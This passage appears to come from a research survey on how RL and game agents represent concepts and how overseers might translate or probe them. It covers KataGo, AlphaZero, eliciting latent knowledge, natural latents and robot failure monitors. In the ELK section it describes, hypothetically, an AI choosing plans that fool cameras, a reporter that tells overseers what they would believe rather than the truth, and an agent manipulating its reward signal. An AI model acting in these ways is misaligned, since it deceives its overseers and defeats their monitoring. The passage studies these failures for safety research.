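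The transformer result shows that convolution can't be the only cause. Wu had said in advance that he didn't know whether a transformer would do better, so the result doesn't refute his broader view that rings are too rare in training. Rarity can't be the whole explanation either, because 18% of KataGo's games in the nine-round training were against an attacker that built rings. Each round used only one attacker, so the network may have trained on many rings but too few kinds. Tseng and colleagues also suspect that self-play is a cause, because a program that only plays itself may never explore positions that neither side evaluates as worth creating.

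### What the program computes instead of a group

KataGo's evaluation of a group depends on whether the group forms a closed ring, which in the edited positions makes little or no difference to whether the group is alive in the human sense. KataGo's evaluation and the human concept almost always agree in ordinary games, so a probe trained on those games to read "alive" or "dead" from KataGo's activations could be very accurate and still give a supervisor no warning about rings.

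The failure doesn't show which part of the judgement is wrong. KataGo might miscount the liberties, or it might count them correctly but treat the ring as if it had two eyes. It might also represent correctly which stones are connected but not use that information. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by probing separately for connections, liberties and eyes, and testing each probe on rings.

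Commenters on the forum post disagreed about what the failure means for the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that different learners tend to converge on the same concepts. One saw it as strong evidence against the hypothesis, because liberties are a very clear concept in a game with simple rules, and KataGo seemed to have learned something slightly different. Wu replied that the true number of liberties and the total that messages produce are both simple concepts, and that ordinary games contain almost no data to distinguish them. Another commenter expected that making networks more robust would bring them closer to the natural concept. The attempted repairs have so far given little support to this prediction, although the newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024.

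In more ordinary positions, networks can also group stones in ways that puzzle experts. In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023), professional players looked at combinations of stones that affected a network's estimate of who was winning. Some made sense to them, but in one game the network treated one set of three stones as good for White and another set, which shared two of those stones, as good for Black, and the players couldn't see why. The difference may reflect something the players missed, an error by the network, or a flaw in the method for dividing credit among the stones.

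### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Chess players have names for hundreds of patterns, and chess programs contain formulas for many of them. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used these formulas to test AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules and self-play without seeing human games.

The concepts ranged from simple facts, such as whether a player has both bishops, to the overall score that the chess program Stockfish 8 gives a position. The team trained a linear probe for each concept on positions from human games. They repeated this for each of the network's 20 main blocks of layers and at many stages of training, which showed when in training and where in the network each concept became readable. As controls, they trained probes on the raw input and probes for random numbers.

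Many concepts first became readable after about 32,000 of the million training steps. By step 64,000, a probe on the tenth block explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. The network also encoded whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so it computes at least one move ahead even without search. A second training run gave similar results.

In a separate analysis, the team used only the human concepts to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning. Early in training, the estimate depended mostly on which pieces each side had. King safety and how freely the pieces could move became important only later.

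The probes failed in several ways:

- Some concepts were never easy to read, especially those involving pawns. The probes may be partly to blame, because the team penalised them for using many activations and there are usually more pawns than other pieces on the board.
- Some concepts, such as threats, were readable in early blocks but much less so in later ones. The network may use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.
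- Some errors seemed to reflect a real difference between the programs. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe's score favoured White more than Stockfish's did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a half-finished exchange of queens because its search will play out the rest, but AlphaZero's network has to take it into account.

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may detect something merely correlated with the human concept, a problem also seen with the toy Pong agent.

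### Extracting new concepts

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't, and to teach them to grandmasters.

They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with worse ones from its search. They assumed that some concept explained the choice and looked for a direction *v* in the network's activations that represented it:

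$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \geq v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t$$

Here *z*⁺ stands for the activations along the chosen continuation and *z*⁻ for those along a worse one. At every step, the concept must be at least as strong in the chosen continuation as in the worse one. Minimising the sum of the absolute values in *v* keeps the direction simple. The inequality is reversed for concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid.

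The team then filtered the candidates in two ways.

1. *Teachability.* They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions where the concept mattered. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. A useful concept should improve its choices more than training on random positions does. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
2. *Novelty.* They collected activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games and the same number in human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from the activations in AlphaZero's games. This removed another 27.1% of those that remained.

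About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The novelty filter is indirect, because a direction that is rare in human games might still represent an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to use.

The team also checked whether directions found in roughly this way affect play. Pushing AlphaZero's activations along the direction for a known human concept helped it solve more puzzles involving that concept. This is evidence that the network uses some human concepts, which McGrath's probes couldn't show, but it doesn't test whether the network uses the new ones.

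### Testing grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all among the world's top players, first solved puzzles on three or four of the new concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The last column is worked out from the percentages and the number of puzzles.

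| Grandmaster | Before | After | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 of 16 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's position, then retreated it to that square. The grandmaster, who called the idea "clever", solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before seeing AlphaZero's calculations and two of the four new ones afterwards. For another concept, which involved valuing space over material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before seeing its calculations but missed its move in a new one afterwards.

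All four players improved, but together they solved only 11 more puzzles out of 52, and the new puzzles may have been easier. There was also no control group, so the players might have learned something general about AlphaZero's style, such as its willingness to give up material, without learning the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues ruled out a similar explanation for the student network by also training it on random positions. They could test for this in people by giving some grandmasters lessons on unrelated puzzles.

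The results still suggest that people can learn something from a concept that has no name. The team could describe the new concepts only loosely, as mixtures of familiar ideas such as gaining space and restricting the opponent's pieces. Like the Sokoban agent's arrows, these concepts are about plans rather than particular things on the board. A few puzzles can't show whether a grandmaster's version of a concept would match AlphaZero's in unusual positions.

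### Concepts with numbers instead of names

In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) built agents whose concepts are identified only by number. Pravetz trained an agent to play Go on a 7 × 7 board, sorted its activations into 64 clusters, and then trained a new policy that received only the number of the current cluster. When the original agent was trained with PPO, the new policy won 99.1% of its games against the program GnuGo, about the same share as the original agent.

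Changing the cluster number changed the policy's move in 69.4% of 2,500 tests. Playing random moves whenever the board was in cluster 16 cut the policy's win rate from 100% to 51.8%, although this cluster covered only 15.4% of positions. Doing the same for the most common cluster cut the win rate by only 9.4 percentage points.

This shows that the new policy uses the clusters, which were its only description of the board, but not that the original agent divided positions in the same way. The clusters also changed considerably when Pravetz repeated the sorting with different random starting points. Agreement between the runs was 0.21, on a scale where 1 means identical clusters and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

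High win rates are weak evidence of useful concepts here, because one policy that received the same cluster number in every position still won 97.2% of its games. On Breakout, the same method produced a policy that played no better than random.

Pravetz didn't test whether the clusters correspond to anything Go players would recognise. Someone could test this by showing players some positions from cluster 16 and asking them to pick out others from the same cluster. Even if players succeeded, the cluster would be a type of board position, and the policy would still have no separate unit for each group of stones.

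## Translating an agent's concepts for human overseers

Grandmasters could learn a little about AlphaZero's concepts by studying its moves. An overseer who has to approve an agent's plans rarely has time for that, and needs a translation into terms they already use, such as "the ball is near the top". In most experiments so far, researchers could check such a translation because they could see the objects themselves. Translation is much harder when the overseer can't see what they are asking about.

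### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary vault in which an AI operates many sensors and mechanical devices to protect a diamond. The AI's predictor takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

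Some of these plans look good because the diamond is safe, and others because a thief takes it and makes the camera show a false picture. To predict that false footage correctly, the predictor must represent in some form that the camera would stop showing the room. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report facts that it has used but that don't appear in its output. Extra cameras would help, but a capable enough search might find plans that fool those too.

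The obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on simple situations where they are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in situations they don't understand.

Christiano and colleagues analyse this approach by assuming that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The person's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor's might have a variable for what is at each point in space. A translation would find the points that contain the diamond and check which of the person's locations they fall in.

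*Ontology identification* is the problem of matching an AI's probabilistic model of the world to a person's when the two correspond in some way. This is easy in the example because both networks contain diamonds. But the AI might instead describe the world at a finer level of physics, or predict social events without representing individual people. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches that a person wouldn't recognise as abstractions.

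### Two reporters with the same answers

A reporter could learn to answer the training questions in two ways.

- The *direct translator* works out what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond and puts that into the person's terms.
- The *human simulator* takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

If a thief fakes the picture well enough, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is still there. But they agree in every situation that people understand, and only those situations have reliable labels, so both get the same training loss. If the labellers make mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, because it makes the same mistakes.

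*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) applies to AI a problem that the philosopher Quine raised about human languages. Suppose a linguist sees someone point at a rabbit and say "gavagai". The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", and whenever one of these meanings fits, so do the others. So two speakers' use of the same word doesn't show that they have the same concept.

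### A reader that follows the paddle

A probe trained to predict the ball's height can instead track the height of the opponent's paddle, as it did in the toy Pong agent. A smaller example shows when better labels would fix this. Suppose an agent encodes the height of the opponent's paddle and nothing else about where the ball is. The opponent follows the ball with a slight delay, so the ball is half a unit above the paddle when rising and half a unit below it when falling. We train a linear probe to predict the ball's height on six frames of ordinary play. The paddle is at 2, 2, 5, 5, 8 and 8, and the ball is at 1.5, 2.5, 4.5, 5.5, 7.5 and 8.5.

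The best linear fit estimates the ball's height as equal to the paddle's height. This estimate is never off by more than half a unit and accounts for 96% of the variation in the ball's height. The opponent's paddle then stops at 5.

| Situation | Ball | Opponent's paddle | Reader's report | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary play | 7.5 | 8 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Paddle stopped | 7 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
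| Paddle stopped | 9 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Paddle stopped | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

No other reader would fix this, because the agent's activations don't contain the ball's height. An accurate translation could give at most the position of the opponent's paddle.

If the agent also has a second unit that holds the ball's true height, training with correct labels would pick that unit, since it has no error. But if the labellers can't see the ball clearly and write down the paddle's height instead, the paddle unit fits their labels perfectly, while the ball unit is off by 0.5 every time. Training then picks the paddle unit again, even though the agent now represents the ball. This reader is a simple human simulator, because it reports what the labellers would believe.

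In Pong, the remedy is to stop the paddle in some training frames and read the ball's height from the game's memory. The equivalent training data for the vault would be cases where a plan fools every camera, and people can't label those correctly.

### Penalties for the wrong reporter

If the two reporters can't be distinguished by their answers, a penalty on how a reporter computes those answers might distinguish them. Christiano and colleagues tried several such penalties and found a way each might fail.

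Penalising complexity should favour the direct translator when the predictor's model is similar to the human one, because translating between them is then simpler than modelling all of human reasoning, as the human simulator must. The more the two models differ, the more complex the translator becomes. If the predictor reasons about atoms, a rule for counting the people in a room could be more complicated than a model of what a person would believe. Penalising computation time has a similar weakness, but Christiano and colleagues thought it more promising because a direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done.

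Another idea is to penalise reporters for reading the variables that the predictor computes last, since these describe the footage. The reporter could get around this by answering "yes" as soon as the predictor has computed either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. A careful thief tampers with the camera before taking the diamond, so the reporter would answer "yes" before the predictor had computed whether the theft takes place.

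The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because the human simulator answers "yes" whenever the footage looks fine. But a reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick which of the situations that fit the footage to describe, so its answers would vary more without being more accurate.

These counterexamples show that no penalty on the list guarantees a direct translator. The team wanted a method that works even in the worst case and trained no reporters, so the counterexamples don't show how often training would produce a human simulator in practice. The team was unsure how much of ELK's remaining difficulty lay in ontology identification, and gave 50% and 5% as examples of possible shares.

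### Natural latents

Translation would be easier if agents and people tended to form the same concepts. John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which came up in the debate about KataGo, predicts that they will. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* adds that, for most systems, a small summary of the system is enough to predict its effects on distant things, and that these summaries are the concepts people use.

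Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result that supports part of this. Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and make the same predictions about them. Each explains the observations with a hidden variable, or *latent*. Alice's latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

$$\text{Mediation:}\quad P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

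$$\text{Redundancy:}\quad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \leq \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \leq \varepsilon$$

Mediation means that once Alice knows Λ, seeing one part of the world gives her no further information about the other. Redundancy means that she can work out Λ almost exactly from either part alone. H is the uncertainty that remains, measured in bits, and ε is a small number. The temperature of a gas approximately meets both conditions. We can estimate it from any sizeable region of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed motions in one region give us almost no information about those in a distant region.

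If Alice's latent is natural, she can compute it from any latent Bob uses that also meets the mediation condition, because Bob's latent must contain everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, including Alice's latent. Alice's latent is sure to be translatable only if she can compute it from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, since Bob could use either one as his latent.

The result tolerates small errors. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether the first had more heads or tails. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows only the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same question, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

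The six frames of Pong show what the theorem leaves open. Let X₁ be the ball's height and X₂ the paddle's, and let Λ be "low", "middle" or "high". Either height determines Λ, and Λ fixes the paddle's height, so the ball's height adds no further information about it. Λ is therefore an exact natural latent, and a person and an agent could translate it perfectly. But Λ is no more about the ball than about the paddle, and once the paddle stops, the two heights no longer determine the same level.

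It would help to choose two patches of the ball's surface as X₁ and X₂ instead, because what they had in common would be facts about the ball. But the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide up what they observe, so it can't show that an agent will separate the ball from the paddle.

### Agents that keep only what reward requires

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues against expecting a wide variety of systems to converge on the same abstractions. One reason to doubt convergence in RL agents is that the theorem is about agents that predict what they observe, while a policy only has to choose actions. A Pong policy can earn nearly full reward from the difference between two paddle heights, which explains little of what happens on the screen. Such a variable doesn't meet the mediation condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

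Wentworth and Lorell would reply that a natural latent is the smallest variable that meets the mediation condition, so a system with limited storage that has to predict one part of the world from another should tend to keep it. They offer this as an intuition rather than a theorem. It suggests that agents will keep more human-like variables as their tasks become more varied. The CoinRun results fit this prediction, but KataGo has played an enormous variety of positions and still misjudges rings.

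Wentworth and Lorell also point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples and that neural networks contain many concepts people can interpret. This is decent evidence that concepts often converge. But many of those networks learned from text and photographs that people made, so their concepts may match ours because of the data and not because the concepts are natural.

For agents built on language models, either explanation would be good news, as long as RL doesn't undo the match. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) compared people's concepts with those of three families of language models at different stages of training. Training on example answers and on human preferences brought the models' concepts closer to people's, while RL on tasks with checkable answers had a weaker effect. Few models had suitable saved versions, so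 this evidence is preliminary.

### Whether a network has an ontology

A more basic objection is that "ontology" may be the wrong description of a network. The word suggests that an agent works in two stages, first describing the scene and then reasoning about the description:

$$F(x) = R(O(x))$$

Here *O* turns the input *x* into a description, and *R* turns the description into an action. In a real network, every layer may do some of both. There may be no layer where description ends, or several that each give a different description. In AlphaZero, for example, a probe could detect threats much better in early blocks than in later ones, so a list of its concepts would depend on which block someone probed.

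One reply is that an ontology, in a weaker sense, is just the way a system tells one thing from another, and it needn't be a separate stage. Even a light sensor that switches at a certain brightness divides the world into light and dark. Every agent has an ontology in this sense, and experiments can test whether part of it matches a human category.

Christiano and colleagues accept that a real predictor would be messier than a Bayesian network. They expect this to make honest reporting harder, if anything, so a method that fails on a Bayesian network shouldn't be trusted on a real predictor.

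These replies justify looking for individual concepts. Researchers could redirect the maze agent by editing its cheese channels without knowing where its description of the maze ended. But the replies give little reason to expect a complete dictionary of everything an agent represents.

### When the agent's model changes

A translation can also stop working because the agent learns something. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world. If the agent replaces the model, the goal may no longer be well defined, which de Blanc calls an *ontological crisis*. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. It might then adopt a quantum model in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects.

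De Blanc proposes translating the new model's states into the old one's and valuing them accordingly:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s') = \sum_{s} \phi(s \mid s')\, U_{\text{old}}(s)$$

Here φ(s | s′) is the probability that the new state *s′* corresponds to the old state *s*. De Blanc chooses φ and a translation in the other direction so that each model's predictions match the other's as closely as possible.

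In the worked example, an agent models its corridor as having four locations, and its goal is to be at the right-hand end. It can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The table shows the translation de Blanc's program found. The last row applies the same translation to a different goal.

| New location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
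|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old location | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |
| Value if the goal was old location 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the goal was old location 2 | 0 | 1 | about 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The original goal is preserved because the end of the corridor is easy to recognise in both models. The other goal becomes partly ambiguous, since the middle location now counts as half right. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states and is too slow for large ones.

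An agent avoids the crisis if its goal is defined by its inputs, as RL does with the reward signal, because the set of possible inputs stays the same. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about the world, not the signal, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal. The vault has the same problem because its AI looks for good footage.

A supervisor's labels for an agent's concepts can go out of date when developers retrain the agent. A probe that used to detect a diamond may now detect something else, so someone has to test it again.

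### Building concepts in, reading them out or aligning them

Developers can deal with a mismatch between an agent's concepts and human ones by building human concepts into the agent, adjusting its concepts during training, or reading them after training.

SCoBots are an example of the first option, since they act only on quantities that people can read and prune. But someone has to list the right concepts in advance and supply their values. Readable concepts also didn't stop the Pong agent from following the opponent. In the vault example, a "diamond present" variable would be useful only if something other than the camera could set it correctly.

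Reading concepts out of a trained agent doesn't restrict what it learns, but an ordinary probe finds only the categories its trainer thought of. *Asking without Telling* (2020) partly avoids this. Its classifiers learn to answer a yes-or-no question from a language model's activations by first sorting each case into one of several unnamed subclasses. The subclasses partly matched familiar categories, such as whether a name refers to a person. They also included distinctions missing from the human labels, such as between large and small numbers. Someone still has to work out what each subclass means.

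The third option is *concept alignment*, getting people and AI systems to understand the world through the same concepts. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue in *Concept Alignment* that this has to come before aligning values. For example, a young child thinks the taller of two glasses holds more juice, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. An adult and a child could therefore both want fair shares and still disagree about which shares are fair.

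Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, tested a machine's side of this problem. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an observer watches someone act and infers what they find rewarding. Suppose Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she doesn't know that the building is unlocked, she goes to the restaurant, and an observer may conclude that she prefers it. The team's model considers Alice's beliefs and preferences together:

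$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\, P(R, \tilde{T})$$

Here ζ is the route she took, *R* is what she finds rewarding, and T̃ is how she thinks the town works. The standard method assumes that T̃ is correct and infers only *R*.

The team simulated people walking through three small mazes with hidden shortcuts. In the hardest case, the walker didn't know about the shortcuts and could reach their preferred goal in only one of the three mazes. The standard method inferred with confidence that the walker preferred the other goal, while the joint model inferred the correct preference. Of 100 human participants who watched the same routes, 70% were right about this case, compared with 98% or 99% for the other three cases.

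The joint model's answers correlated with people's at 0.970, compared with 0.757 for the standard method, but each correlation is based on only four cases. The researchers also told the model which concept the walker might lack, whereas a real person could lack any of countless concepts.

Concept alignment can also work in the other direction, by pulling an agent's concepts towards human ones. *GRAIL* (2026) does this for an RL agent. It asks a language model for a rough function that defines each concept, and adds a penalty when the agent's version gives different values on a grid of test points. This avoids asking people for labels, but the agent's concept can be only as good as the rough function. In the vault, that function would need to give correct values for the cases that fool people.

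No training set will cover every misunderstanding, so *Alignment Games* (2026) treats concept alignment as something people and AI systems do while they work together. It offers moves for exposing and repairing conceptual differences that shared words may hide. These moves could help with misunderstandings that either side can notice.

### Failure alarms in robots

Developers of robot controllers already read the controllers' internal states to detect when a robot is about to fail. Most of these controllers start from models trained on images and text, and learn to move by imitating demonstrations rather than from reward, so they are more likely than the Atari agents to have human-like categories.

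Some detectors don't translate anything. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, measure how unusual a controller's last-layer features *f* are compared with those from its training data:

$$d^2 = (f - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f - \mu)$$

Here μ is the average of the training features and Σ describes how they vary together. With a single feature, *d* would be the number of standard deviations from the average. A second signal measures how much the robot's latest plan differs from the part of its previous plan it hasn't carried out yet.

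Neither signal was reliable alone. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the plan signal scored 0.95 and the feature signal 0.73 for one controller in a task with blocks. For another controller, in a task with a drawer, the plan signal scored 0.83 and the feature signal 0.90. An alarm that used both signals scored 0.81 in the first task and 0.91 in the second. Seligmann and colleagues note that an unusual situation needn't lead to failure, and a high score doesn't show what went wrong.

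Internal features can even be a worse guide than behaviour. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a failure detector that uses the disagreement between successive plans, the size of the planned movements, the time elapsed and a description of the task, but not the controller's activations. The table compares it with SAFE-MLP, which is trained on internal features. Each figure is the percentage of the time that a failed attempt gets a higher alarm score than a successful one, based on the first quarter of each attempt. Guessing would give 50%.

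| Robot controller | SAFE-MLP: familiar / new tasks | ActProbe: familiar / new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 77.3 / 58.9 | 80.1 / 71.4 |
| OpenVLA | 80.9 / 67.9 | 76.3 / 73.8 |
| GR00T | 74.2 / 61.5 | 77.4 / 76.3 |
| π₀.₅ | 73.7 / 71.0 | 70.0 / 73.8 |

Huang and colleagues think that internal features mix how the scene looks with what the controller is doing, so a detector learns the scenes it was trained on. This is plausible, though a detector with so few inputs is also less able to overfit. Either way, a reading that works on familiar tasks may not work on new ones.

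In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) try to explain failures as well as detect them. They train a sparse autoencoder on a controller's activations and name a feature after a fact, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper about to close", only if the feature is active almost exclusively when that fact is true, including on new attempts. If the "gripper about to close" feature is active while the "gripper near the bowl" feature is not, their system, MIND, can report that the robot decided to close its gripper too early.

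A monitor using only the named features scored 0.991 at detecting failures of π₀.₅ in simulation, compared with 0.988 for one using the full set of activations, and it raised half as many false alarms. At least in this case, limiting the monitor to readable features did not make it perform worse.

The researchers also held individual features at high values while the robot ran, to test whether the controllers use them. In OpenVLA, this made the arm move in the named direction for 12 of 14 movement concepts. In π₀.₅, it moved the arm the opposite way. Raising the feature for one direction cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. The feature's name still predicted what the robot would do, but a supervisor who tried to steer with the feature would have moved the arm the wrong way.

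The explanations were much less reliable than the alarms. MIND identified the type of failure correctly in only 15 of 48 cases with OpenVLA. A simple rule applied to the same record did about as well, so the main problem is probably that the list of concepts covers too little of each task. On a physical robot, the main monitors weren't clearly better than chance, partly because operators ended failing attempts after about two seconds. Of the variants the team had chosen in advance, the best caught 8 of 11 failures in a task with a stove, with one false alarm.

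Other monitors have similar gaps. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes one that checks for two kinds of failure, erratic movement and lack of progress. According to the paper, these may not cover every failure, and the monitor detects failures as they happen instead of predicting them.

All these tests also depend on someone knowing which attempts failed. A simulator or an operator can detect that a robot has dropped a bowl, but an undetected theft from the vault would go into the records as a success. A monitor trained on those records would learn to treat the theft as normal. A detector of unusual features might still raise an alarm, but the alarm wouldn't show the supervisor that the diamond was gone.
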